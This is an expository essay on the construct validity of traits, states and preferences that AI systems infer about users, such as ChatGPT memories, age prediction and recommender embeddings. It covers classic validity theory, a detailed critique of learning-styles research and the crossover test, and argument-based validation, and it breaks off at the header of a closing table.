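# Construct validity when AI systems infer users' traits, emotions and preferences

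## How AI systems model their users, and what makes a measure valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a particular attribute, such as intelligence or anxiety. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for their own tests, because most of the attributes they study can't be observed directly. The same problem now arises when AI systems such as chatbots, tutoring programs and recommendation systems infer a user's personality, mood or taste in films and adapt to what they infer. A system's user model is everything it stores or computes about a user for this purpose. A single statement in the model, such as "prefers short answers" or "is frustrated", is a label. If a label is wrong, or refers to nothing real, adapting to it may leave the user worse off than ignoring it.

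### How systems build a user model

The easiest user models to inspect are written in sentences. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has kept written memories since April 2024. At first it wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles notes on the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a newer version that revises the notes over time and offers the user a summary to correct. Some notes repeat what the user said outright ("I'm vegetarian"), while others are inferred from earlier conversations, such as a traveler's preference for quiet dinners over crowded bars. Users ask for few of these notes. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command, close to the 4% of 2,050 memories that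 Dash, Wu and colleagues reported in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026).

Other systems produce a score or a category. A classifier is a program that learns from examples with known answers to sort new cases into categories. OpenAI uses one to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says the inputs include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. Developers can also produce scores with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method in which the model reads a person's writing and then fills in a questionnaire as that person would. The questionnaire covers the Big Five, five broad dimensions of personality that many psychologists use, such as extraversion. Its ordinary scoring key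 turns the answers into trait scores. Developers also try to infer more temporary states. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) lists emotions, motivations and cognitive engagement among the targets.

Recommendation systems often represent users as lists of unnamed numbers. In matrix factorization, a standard technique, the system gives each user a list of numbers u and each film or product a list of numbers v. It predicts the user's rating by multiplying matching entries and adding the results (r = u · v), and it adjusts all the lists until the predictions come close to the ratings it has. Clicks can stand in for ratings. Nobody specifies in advance what the numbers should represent. An engineer may notice that people with a high third number watch a lot of horror films and name that number "thrill-seeking", but the mathematics does not favor this reading over others, because rotating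 all the user and item lists together changes the individual entries and leaves every prediction the same.

The numbers in such a list are latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities that a statistical model uses to explain observed data. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Calling the third number "thrill-seeking" makes the stronger claim that it measures a construct, and good predictions of film ratings are not enough to justify that claim.

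Labels also differ in the kind of attribute they refer to. "Anxious user" might refer to a trait, meaning a lasting disposition to become anxious, or to a state, which may pass within the hour. "Prefers short answers" describes a preference, which can differ from a need, meaning something that would benefit the person. For example, a student may prefer finished solutions but would learn more from working through the steps.

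Checking a label requires a criterion, which is independent evidence of whether the label is right. Age verification is a good criterion for age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult misclassified as a minor can verify their age, and that a successful check removes the teen protections. No comparable document establishes whether someone is anxious, so the usual substitutes are the person's own report or the judgment of a friend or clinician, all of which can be mistaken. A criterion can also be a worse measure than the one it is used to check. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people at first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, but they now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree.

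### Reliability and stability

Suppose someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 70.1, 70.2 and 70.1 kilograms. The scale is reliable because it gives nearly the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If it reads 75 six months later, the person has probably gained weight. Their weight was not stable, but the scale may still be reliable. Neither reliability nor stability guarantees a correct reading. A scale that always adds three kilograms is reliable, and so is one stuck at 70.

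With only one reading in January and one in July, nobody can tell an unreliable scale from a changed body. The same holds for scores from a test. Under simple assumptions (equal reliability on both dates, and errors that have nothing to do with each other or with the true values), the correlation between the two sets of scores is a product:

retest correlation = reliability × stability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures go together, and stability here is the correlation between people's true values on the two dates. A retest correlation of .60 could come from a test with a reliability of .60 given to people whose relative positions did not change, or from a test with a reliability of .80 given to people whose stability was .75. Repeating the measurement before people's true values have time to change gives an estimate of reliability alone.

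How stable a score should be depends on the construct, as Cronbach and Meehl noted about retesting. A score that barely changes in a year is encouraging if it is supposed to reflect extraversion, but a bad sign if it is supposed to reflect anger.

Written memories complicate this because the system retrieves the same stored sentence word for word, even if the person has changed. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for dinner tips in Singapore. After the trip, the system still has that memory and answers a request for takeout with restaurants in Singapore, although the user is now on another continent.

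### Three accounts of validity

Testers used to judge a test mainly by its correlation with an outside criterion. That suits an employer who wants to know which applicants will do well and does not care what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl asked what more is needed when someone interprets the score as a measure of an attribute for which no fully adequate criterion exists. In their worked example, which uses invented figures, Test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students would sweat too and X might measure academic ambition instead.

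Further studies can separate these readings because they imply different results elsewhere. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Among four groups, patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest and psychopathic personalities lowest. Correlations with social class, vocational aim and values are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network, meaning a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things. The more of the network's predictions come true, the stronger the case for the interpretation. Repeated failures weaken the case, and Cronbach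 and Meehl wrote that "rationalization", or making up an explanation afterwards to fit the results, does not validate a construct.

A developer would first have to decide whether "anxious user" refers to a trait or a state, and write down the network of relations the label should have. If it is a state, the label should appear more often in the hours before an exam and agree with what users report feeling at the time. The relations that should be absent matter just as much. For example, the label should not depend on the topic, because a calm student writing an essay on panic attacks uses many of the same words as a person having one.

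Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to report construct validity as a degree, with bounds where possible. If a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. Few researchers have carried out this program. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, as a result, the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. If the only evidence for an AI system's validity is that it agrees with one of those measures, its validity is also in doubt.

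The psychologist Samuel Messick broadened the idea. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them, rather than to the test itself. A "score" here is any summary of regularities in behavior, including a verbal one, so a sentence in a chatbot's memory would qualify. Two faults threaten the interpretation. An assessment may be too narrow, as when an anxiety detector reacts to worried words and misses people who go quiet. Or it may pick up irrelevant differences, as when the detector reacts to typing errors and marks people with dyslexia as distressed. Messick sorted the evidence for and against an interpretation into six aspects, which apply to "anxious user" roughly as follows.

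| Aspect | What the evidence concerns | A question about "anxious user" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Coverage of the construct | Do the messages contain several signs of anxiety, or only worried words? |
| Substantive | The processes behind the responses | Does anxiety change how people write to a chatbot? |
| Structural | The fit between scoring and construct | Should one panicked message outweigh twenty calm ones? |
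| Generalizability | Whether the meaning holds across groups, settings and tasks | Does the label mean the same for teenagers, or in German? |
| External | Relations with other measures | Does the label agree with an anxiety questionnaire and differ from a measure of anger? |
| Consequential | Values in the interpretation and effects of use | What happens to the users whom the system treats as anxious? |

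The consequential aspect of validity is the controversial one. It covers both the name given to a trait and what happens when people use the scores. A user who asks the same question three times might be called "anxious" or "careful", but "anxious" suggests offering reassurance, while "careful" suggests giving more detail. As for the use of scores, Messick counts harm against validity only when it stems from a fault in the measurement. If a chatbot mistakes a calm user's typing errors for distress and so withholds blunt medical information, any resulting harm counts against validity. If the user really is anxious and withholding the information still does harm, the measurement may be sound, and the policy is at fault. In an earlier report, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) also described validity as a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower.

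Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of this causal link, but they do not make a test valid. For example, a sound meter does not measure the brightness of lightning, even though thunder tends to be louder when the lightning looks brighter, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance.

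This sets a harder standard for "anxious user". The user's anxiety has to exist, differences in it have to alter what the user types, and those alterations have to alter the label. Borsboom and colleagues accordingly want validation research to study the process that carries the effect from the attribute to the score. An experimenter could put some volunteers under mild time pressure, check that it makes them more anxious, keep the topic of conversation fixed and see whether the label follows. (Cronbach and Meehl had also recommended experiments that change the attribute on purpose.)

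Even a sound causal link may hold only for differences between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in an earlier article, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that a measurement model of such differences does not apply to an individual unless it also represents processes at the individual level. A score might correctly rank a thousand users by how anxious they usually are and still fail to track one user's anxiety from morning to evening. This matters for user models because "is anxious" normally describes one person at one time.

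The three accounts differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Anyone responsible for a label should want to know whether it harms people, and whether to call that a question of "validity" is mostly a matter of terminology. The disagreement about causes is more substantial. A good fit with a network is not conclusive because, as Cronbach and Meehl conceded, networks in psychology are loose. Anxiety, low confidence and plain confusion could produce many of the same correlations. The causal definition specifies what has to be true but doesn't supply a complete procedure for finding out, and one of the best tools for that is still to test predictions about which relations should be present and which absent. A developer can reasonably treat the causal claim as the hypothesis and use the network to test it, which gives stronger or weaker evidence even if the claim itself is either true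 or false.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Engineers usually evaluate a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases in which its output matches a known answer. Accuracy is only as meaningful as those answers. *Learning Style Identification Using Semi-Supervised Self-Taught Labeling* (2024) mentions a classifier that assigned students to learning styles with 76% accuracy, based on their activity logs in Moodle, an online course platform. The logs may contain information about which category a student falls into, but this does not show that the category has any bearing on how the student should learn, and learning styles failed the decisive test of whether it does. Similarly, a program that receives birth dates can predict star signs with 100% accuracy, but this is not evidence for astrology.

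An accuracy figure can also overstate how well a classifier works. If 70 of 100 students belong to one category, a classifier that puts every student in that category is right 70% of the time. Even when the attribute is real, the classifier may have learned to detect something else that often occurs with it. Suppose most of the anxious people in the training examples were students and most of the calm ones were not. A classifier could then do well by detecting mentions of coursework, but it would misclassify an anxious pensioner.

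A company that only wants to predict which users will leave a chat within a minute can use any score that predicts this well, just as a test can predict sweaty palms without any theory of anxiety. But if the company renames the score "anxious user" and has the chatbot respond with reassurance, it also needs evidence that the score measures anxiety, which accurate predictions of who leaves don't provide. Impatient people leave early too, and reassurance would probably make them leave sooner.

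A system that acts on a label relies on the answers to four questions, which it makes sense to ask in order. Is the variable real? Does the system measure it, or only something correlated with it? Does it last long enough for the system to use? And does acting on it help the user more than a generic response, given without any information about the user?

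## Learning styles: a popular basis for personalization that failed its test

Teachers were adapting lessons to students' labels long before software did, and the best-known label is the learning style. In the theory's popular form, visual learners supposedly learn best from pictures and diagrams, auditory learners from speech, and kinesthetic learners from handling things and practicing. Neil Fleming, an educational developer in New Zealand, added a category for people who learn best from reading and writing. This version is called VARK, for visual, aural, read/write and kinesthetic.

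*Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning* (Coffield, Moseley and colleagues, 2004) identified 71 rival learning-style schemes and examined 13 of them closely. Australian Catholic University's *Learning styles*, a guide to teaching methods, cites a review of 37 studies in which 89% of some 15,000 educators believed in learning styles.

### How a questionnaire assigns a style

VARK-Learn's *The VARK Questionnaire* (2019) has 16 questions, most of them about everyday situations. One is about how a doctor should explain a heart problem. Choosing something to read adds a point for read/write, a diagram for visual, a spoken description for aural, and a plastic model for kinesthetic. Students may circle several answers or skip a question. They then use a chart to convert their answers to V, A, R and K, and add up each letter. Researchers usually take the highest total as the student's style.

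The questions cover what students like, what they would do and what they believe would work for them, but they don't measure how much a student learns from any format. The category names can also mislead. VARK classifies watching a video as kinesthetic, and maps, charts and diagrams as visual, so a student who learns everything from video tutorials could be classified as a kinesthetic learner. Other researchers put people who prefer reading under "visual", although VARK gives them a separate category, so two systems could both label someone a visual learner but provide different material.

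Fleming sometimes claimed less for the questionnaire than many of its users do. In a 1992 article, Fleming and Colleen Mills presented it as a way to get students to reflect on how they study. In *Learning Styles Again* (2006), Fleming and Baume wrote that a learning style is not a set of scores on an inventory.

### Preferences, types and the matching hypothesis

Calling someone a visual learner combines three claims: that the student prefers pictures, that this preference makes the student one of a few stable types, and that the student will learn more from teaching that uses pictures. The third is the matching hypothesis, the claim that people do better when treatment matches their type. Testing students and preparing separate materials for each style makes sense only if the matching hypothesis is true. A preference alone might justify offering a choice of formats, but the existence of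 types would not by itself justify any change in teaching.

There is good evidence that people have learning preferences. In *Learning Styles* (2008), a review commissioned by a psychology journal, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues accepted that people will state preferences and that their answers on one day predict their answers on another. The answers also predict some behavior. When the psychologists Laura Massa and Richard Mayer gave college students an electronics lesson, stated preferences correlated with whether the students chose words or pictures to explain the technical terms. But a preference for pictures is not the same as skill with them. In *Three Facets of Visual and Verbal Learners*, Mayer and Massa gave 95 students 14 measures and found that style questionnaires, learning preferences and spatial ability fell on separate factors, or groups of measures that tend to rise and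 fall together.

The claim about types has much weaker support. If types exist, a visual learner should pick the visual answer fairly consistently across questions. Psychologists measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a reliability estimate for which .70 is a common minimum. *Evidence for a Common Multi-Modal Learning Style in Young Adults?* (2020) cites alphas of only .54, .56 and .38 for the visual, auditory and kinesthetic scales of one questionnaire, the Barsch Learning Style Inventory. Leite and colleagues (2010) judged VARK's reliability adequate but warned about its wording and scoring. *Revealing figures behind the styles* (Coffield, 2004) reports that none of the most popular instruments Coffield's team examined had adequate independent validation, and that some of the best-known were so unreliable that the team recommended people stop using them.

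Consistent answers would still not establish separate types. In the 2020 study, 242 Norwegian university students completed the Barsch inventory and a second questionnaire. Their answers did not group into the three expected styles on either one. Instead, the scores tended to rise together, with a single factor accounting for up to 40% of the variance. A student who reported learning well by ear was also likely to report learning well by eye and by hand.

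Many people have no single learning style for teaching to match. Across 11 studies that gave university students the VARK questionnaire, the share who preferred more than one style ranged from 13% to 76%. Experimenters often exclude such people. For an experiment with fifth-graders, Rogowsky and colleagues kept 34 children and left out 73 whose preferences for seeing and hearing were similar. A school that used the same questionnaire would still have to decide how to teach children like those 73.

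Even people with a clear learning style may not recognize it. Brown (2023), in *The persistence of matching teaching and learning styles*, describes a study by Krätzig and Arbuthnott in which the style students chose for themselves matched a questionnaire's result in only 44.6% of cases. With three equally common categories, a third would match by chance.

None of this settles whether matching works. Even if people don't fall into types, how strongly they prefer pictures could still predict who benefits from them. Styles could also be real even if matching fails. An article in Tes, a British magazine for teachers, illustrates this with an imaginary cancer drug tailored to the patient's blood type, which could do no better than ordinary treatment even though blood types are real.

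### The crossover test

Pashler and colleagues set out what an experiment must do to test the learning-styles hypothesis. Researchers first use a measure of learning style to divide students into groups, such as visual and auditory learners. Within each group, they randomly assign students to a teaching method, such as pictures or speech, so that the keener students cannot all choose the same one. All the students then take the same test so that their scores are comparable. The results support the hypothesis only if they show a crossover interaction, in which one method is best for one group and a different method is best for the other.

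The invented test scores below illustrate why a weaker result is not enough. Each pair gives the score with pictures, then the score with speech.

| Pattern | Visual learners | Auditory learners | Gain from matching (visual, auditory) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures help both groups equally | 80, 60 | 80, 60 | +20, −20 | Pictures for everyone |
| Pictures help both groups, visual learners more | 80, 60 | 75, 65 | +20, −10 | Pictures for everyone |
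| Crossover | 80, 70 | 70, 80 | +10, +10 | Match |
| Crossover, with one group stronger overall | 90, 80 | 50, 60 | +10, +10 | Match |

The pattern in which pictures help everyone, but help visual learners more, is the most likely to mislead. Matching raises visual learners' scores by 20 points and lowers auditory learners' scores by only 10, so students average 72.5 with matched teaching and 67.5 with mismatched teaching. A researcher who compared only those two averages would report that matching works, even though the average would be 77.5 if the school gave everyone pictures.

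A graph of these scores can also mislead. With the two methods on the horizontal axis and a line for each group, the lines cross, because visual learners outscore auditory learners with pictures and auditory learners outscore visual learners with speech. With the groups on the horizontal axis and a line for each method, the lines don't cross, because both groups score higher with pictures. Pashler and colleagues accept a crossover only in the second kind of graph.

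In other respects their test is lenient. Any crossover passes, including one in which visual learners do best with speech. That result would contradict the matching hypothesis but still give teachers a reason to know a student's style. One group can also outscore the other whatever the method. Pashler and colleagues granted that sorting might sometimes be worthwhile without a crossover, if a method helped one group and made no difference to the other, but they found no such result in the literature on learning styles. The test also doesn't require all students to be alike, since the best method can depend on other differences, such as what a student already knows.

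### What the experiments found

Among thousands of publications, Pashler and colleagues found one study that might meet their conditions. Sternberg and colleagues had tested 324 gifted high school students for analytical, creative and practical ability, and taught a psychology course in versions that emphasized different abilities. Students whose teaching matched their strongest ability did better on two of three kinds of assessment. Pashler and colleagues considered this weak evidence because the result depended on 112 selected students, heavily processed scores and the removal of outliers for unspecified reasons. The study also concerned abilities rather than the styles that companies were selling tests for. Several other studies with suitable designs had found no benefit from matching. Pashler and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not adequately support using learning-style assessments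 in general education, but added that many versions of the theory had not been properly tested.

Later experiments on the sensory version mostly had similar results. Rogowsky and colleagues had adults read or listen to passages from a history book and then answer written questions. According to Brown, visual learners did better than auditory learners whether they read or listened, and there was no crossover. The same team's experiment with fifth-graders had a similar outcome. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* (Aslaksen and Lorås, 2018) combined studies of comparable design and found no overall improvement from matching instruction to learning style.

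A larger meta-analysis in 2024 did find a benefit. Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger pooled 21 studies, with 1,712 participants and 101 effect sizes, and found that students did better when teaching matched their style. In The Conversation's *Here’s what happens when teachers tailor their lessons*, Clinton-Lisell explained that the improvement was too small to be worth the time and money. The benefit was g = 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57) in the body of the meta-analysis and g = 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) in its abstract. Since g measures a difference in standard deviations, a g of 0.32 means the average student with matched teaching would score higher than about 63% of students with unmatched teaching.

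Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger then checked how often the results showed the crossover that Pashler and colleagues required, in which at least two styles do better with matched teaching. They found it on 11 of 42 learning measures, or 26%. Another 12 studies reported too little data to be pooled, and four of those described a crossover (the article gives this as 25%, though four of 12 is a third). Only five of the 21 pooled studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that evaluates education research, and most of the studies with a crossover did not meet them. The main shortcoming was that researchers had not reported how reliable their tests were, so it is unclear whether the tests were unreliable.

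### How matching can help on average and still be the wrong policy

The results of one pooled study closely resemble the misleading pattern in the table of invented scores. In *Computer-mediated textual and audio glosses, perceptual style and L2 vocabulary learning*, Rassaei (2018) used a questionnaire to sort learners of English into visual and auditory learners, then gave them a passage with unfamiliar words. Students could click a link to get a word's meaning in their own language, as text in one condition and as audio in another. Text counted as the match for visual learners.

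Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger list four results for each group, covering production and recognition of the words soon after the lesson and later. The gains from matching average about +2.2 for auditory learners and −1.4 for visual learners. The negative average means that visual learners also learned far more from audio, so audio was the better choice for both groups. The eight figures still average +0.4, so the study adds to the pooled benefit of matching. *Acquisition of collocations under different glossing modalities* (Yuan and Tang, 2024) used a similar design with 212 college students in China. Audio again did better overall, and auditory learners who had audio learned the most.

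Some simple algebra separates the two effects at work. Let m be the advantage that audio has over text for learners in general, and k the extra benefit of getting the matching format:

gain from matching for auditory learners = k + m

gain from matching for visual learners = k − m

Rassaei's figures give k = (2.2 − 1.4)/2 = 0.4 and m = (2.2 + 1.4)/2 = 1.8. Both groups gain from matching only if k is larger than m, and here it is much smaller. When the two groups carry equal weight, m cancels out of the average gain, so the pooled g of about 0.3 is roughly an estimate of k. That effect could be real, but it would justify matching only where the available methods are almost equally good, because a method that is better in general by more than about 0.3 should go to everyone.

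Differences of that size are common. An earlier meta-analysis that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger cite found that when a lesson includes pictures, listening to the accompanying words instead of reading them improves learning by g = 0.70. By those figures, even students who prefer reading would learn more by listening. Dividing a lesson into segments that students work through at their own pace improves learning by about 0.32, the same as matching, and requires only one version of the lesson and no questionnaire.

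The share of measures with a crossover is also close to what chance would produce, although Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger don't make this comparison. If neither the method nor the matching made any difference, each group's gain would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and both gains would be positive in a quarter of comparisons between two styles. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger counted a crossover whenever both gains were above zero, however small. One study they counted, by Chen and Sun, had gains of 0.11 and 0.08, each with a standard error of about 0.25.

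### What defenders of the positive result can say

In Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's list of effect sizes, matching helped both groups on 11 measures and clearly harmed both on only three. Chance alone would make the two counts about equal. A general advantage for one method can't explain the imbalance, because it pushes the two groups' gains in opposite directions. Four of the 11 measures come from the same history lesson in one study, which weakens the evidence, but the count still suggests that the imbalance isn't only chance. The pooled benefit also remained after the removal of two studies that had not assigned students at random, and the usual checks gave no sign that journals had suppressed negative results.

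A few individual results are also strong. Kassaian had 66 university students either hear or see new vocabulary, and both auditory and visual learners gained between 0.64 and 0.80 when the format matched their style. Kam and colleagues showed 60 learners of English a video lecture with or without captions, and both style groups gained nearly 0.8 from the format that suited them. In an older review, Hayes et al. counted ten of 17 studies as evidence that a teaching strategy's effect depends on the student's style. That is a weaker condition than a crossover, and Rassaei's study would satisfy it.

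Some of these gains may have little to do with style. Kam and colleagues sorted their students by how much they relied on captions, and people who need captions to follow spoken English may just be weaker listeners. More generally, students may say they prefer reading because they read well. If so, the questionnaire measures skill indirectly, and a reading test would measure it better. The studies with a crossover also have no obvious feature in common. They range from fifth-graders learning about energy to trainee pilots in a flight simulator, so a teacher would have no way of knowing in advance where matching might work.

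The benefit may also come from expectation. Moser and Zumbach (2015) gave students a learning-styles assessment and then told them, falsely, that they had scored as visualizers or as verbalizers. A sham profile, one that is false or randomly assigned, separates the effect of being told about a style from the effect of having it. Students scored higher when the material matched the style they had been told they had, but not when it matched their actual results.

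This matters for the pooled result because most researchers gave students the questionnaire shortly before the lesson. Students who had just said they preferred listening may have tried harder when they got a recording. Only three of the 21 studies clearly put the questionnaire after the lesson, too few for a useful comparison. A gain from expectation would be real, but a false label would produce it just as well as a true one, so a school wouldn't need to measure students' learning styles to get it. Moser and Zumbach (2018), in *Exploring the development and impact of learning styles*, still treated it as an open question whether styles are fixed dispositions or can change.

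Telling students they have a particular learning style is also risky, because they may conclude that they can learn in only one way and stop practicing the others. Other people may also judge them by the label. EducationHQ's *The nonsense learning styles myth has made a huge comeback* describes a 2023 study in which parents, teachers and children rated "visual learners" as more intelligent than "hands-on learners".

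Overall, the experiments don't rule out a small matching effect in some circumstances, which may be due to skill or expectation. They don't support testing students for learning styles and teaching them accordingly.

### Why the belief persists

Most of the research literature seems to favor learning styles. Newton (2015), in *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education*, examined 109 recent papers and found that 89% endorsed learning styles. Only one of them described a test of matching, and it reported too little detail to judge whether the test was proper.

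The educational researchers John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary looked at what the favorable studies measure instead of the effect of matching. Their article draws on 17 meta-analyses, and Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) gives the main figures. Studies that tested matching averaged an effect of d = 0.04, which is practically nothing (d, like g, is in standard deviations). Studies that correlated style scores with achievement averaged r = .24. Hattie told EducationHQ that researchers who favor learning styles have moved away from the matching hypothesis and toward such correlations.

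A correlation between style and achievement cannot support matching, because it doesn't compare teaching methods. Hattie and O'Leary argue that many of these studies confuse styles with learning strategies, which are things students do to learn. David Kolb's Learning Styles Inventory, for example, includes a question about whether people like to analyze things and break them down into parts. If students who say yes get better grades, it is probably because analyzing the material helps, and the sensible response would be to teach everyone to do it.

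Hattie and O'Leary's 0.04 and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's 0.32 probably differ partly because they include different studies. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger included only tests of the sensory version of the theory, and only comparisons in which the instruction that matched one group was a mismatch for another. They suggest that earlier reviews found no effect partly because the individual studies were small. The policy conclusion is the same with either number.

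Teachers' experiences can also seem to confirm the theory. Adding relevant pictures to words helps students in general, so a teacher who starts using more diagrams for visual learners will probably see better results and may credit learning styles. A format that students enjoy is also easy to mistake for one that teaches well. Rereading, for instance, feels easier than answering practice questions but often teaches less, as Australian Catholic University notes. Education Next's *The Stubborn Myth of “Learning Styles”* traces the belief to a misreading of the facts that different parts of the brain process different kinds of information and that people differ in their abilities and preferences.

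Pashler and colleagues suggest that the theory appeals to people because they enjoy finding out what type of person they are, which would also explain the lasting success of the Myers–Briggs personality test. Parents want teachers to treat their child as an individual, and may find it more comfortable to blame poor results on badly matched teaching than on the child. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* adds that the study techniques with good evidence behind them take planning and effort. Vendors also make money from the theory. In 2008 one charged about $5 to classify a student and $1,225 to train a teacher in its method.

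### Software that infers a style from behavior

Some developers observe students instead of giving them questionnaires. *Measuring Learning Styles with Questionnaires Versus Direct Observation of Preferential Choice Behavior* introduced a program that records whether students choose visual or verbal material during a real learning task, and tested it on 103 people learning a second language. More recent systems use machine learning, such as the classifier that sorted students by their activity in Moodle.

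Recording what students choose has an advantage over asking them, because it doesn't rely on their ability to describe themselves. But the choices are evidence that students have preferences, which was never seriously in doubt. A student might click on videos because they are shorter, or because the written explanation is poor.

The questionnaire's low reliability is a further problem for a classifier that learns from its results. Suppose a program measured students' kinesthetic preference without error. Under the usual assumptions about random error, its correlation with a questionnaire scale of reliability .38 would be at most about .62, the square root of .38. A developer who used the questionnaire as the criterion would judge this perfect program mediocre. A program that agreed with the questionnaire more closely would have to be reproducing some of the questionnaire's errors.

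The developer would still have to run the crossover test, however well the software predicts styles. The software makes this test easier to run because it can already deliver both versions of a lesson.

Massa and Mayer (2006) ran a very similar test. They built a computer lesson in electronics with two sets of help screens, one with additional text and the other with diagrams and illustrations. They used nearly 20 measures of preference and ability to classify people as verbal or visual learners, and ran three experiments. Students whose help screens matched their preferences did no better than the others. Brown reports that both kinds of learner learned more from the pictures.

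## Stating what an inferred label claims about the user

The label "visual learner" lasted partly because people treated its three claims as one, so evidence of a preference seemed to support matching teaching to that preference. Anyone validating a label can avoid this mistake by writing down, before collecting data, what the label means, what evidence it is based on and what the system will do because of it.

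### Validation as an argument

The idea comes from educational testing. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to carry out each kind of validity study but gave little help in choosing which ones a particular test needed. This encouraged testers to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get, whether or not it was the evidence the test needed.

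Kane treated the interpretation of a score as an argument from the score to a conclusion or decision. The tester writes out the whole argument, including the assumptions that usually go unstated, and then looks for evidence on the most doubtful ones.

In Kane's main example, a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra it requires, and that the cutoff score is in the right place. Even if all three are true, the placement is useful only if the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and improves students' chances in calculus, and if students who passed the test would gain little from taking it. Kane notes that these assumptions often stay implicit although the argument depends on them. Together they mean that, taking the lost semester into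 account, the remedial course is better for students who fail the test and worse for students who pass. The college is also assuming that sorting students is better than redesigning calculus so that everyone can take it at their own pace. For a user model, the equivalent alternative is to give every user a good generic response.

Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, show how to write such an argument using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. Each step has a datum, a claim, a warrant that connects them, and a rebuttal, which is a condition under which the claim would fail. Each claim then becomes the datum for the next step. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (datum), so he is presumably a British subject (claim), because people born there generally are (warrant), unless he has become an American citizen (rebuttal).

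A chatbot might reason that a user who turned down three party invitations this month dislikes parties, is therefore introverted, and would therefore like ideas for evenings alone. Writing out these steps makes it easy to see how each could be wrong. The user may have had exams, may dislike loud music but love dinner with friends, or may be an introvert who wants help meeting people. Raymond and colleagues found that validation studies in health education often report evidence without stating the assumptions it is supposed to support, so readers can't tell whether anyone checked the important ones.

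### Constructs and the data that stand in for them

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the same discipline to computer systems. They distinguish a construct from its operationalization, the procedure that turns observable data into a measurement of the construct. They argue that computer scientists often treat the two as the same thing, and that developers should state and test the assumptions behind a measurement before anyone uses it.

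Their clearest example is software that American health systems use to choose patients for programs offering extra care. It is meant to find the patients who would benefit most. The developers assumed that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and that those patients will cost the most. But costs also depend on access to care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one system that Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could underestimate Black patients' needs. Replacing costs with a better measure of need would fix this, but the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most would remain untested.

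### The entries in a written claim

A written claim for a label needs seven entries. It starts with the construct and a definition precise enough for two people to agree on whether a given user fits it. "Introverted" can mean a low score on extraversion or a tendency to find company tiring. When a construct has competing definitions, Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to say which one they are using. Even height needs a stated definition, since sitting height may matter more than standing height for someone who uses a wheelchair.

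The next entry records whether the label describes a fact, a trait, a state, a preference or a need. This affects how long the label should hold, which has its own entry. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* gives an example, with details altered for privacy, of a ChatGPT memory that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The memory recorded a passing symptom as a standing description with no end date. Wrong assumptions about time can also distort correct data. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured claimants' income over monthly periods that began when they applied. Jacobs and Wallach recount that if two monthly paychecks of £1,000 fell into one period, the system would treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month.

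The fourth entry lists the evidence, and the fifth lists rival explanations of it. These can include errors that differ between groups. For example, both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by a larger amount, so a system that relied on these figures would misjudge men's height more.

The sixth entry is the criterion, which has to be free of the faults that the label might have. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. They add that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, and that this agreement would hide the shared problem.

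The last entry is the action the label will trigger and what must be true for that action to help. The table gives the entries for four labels.

| Entry | "Is under 18" | "Does not know fractions" | "Is introverted" | "Is a visual learner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
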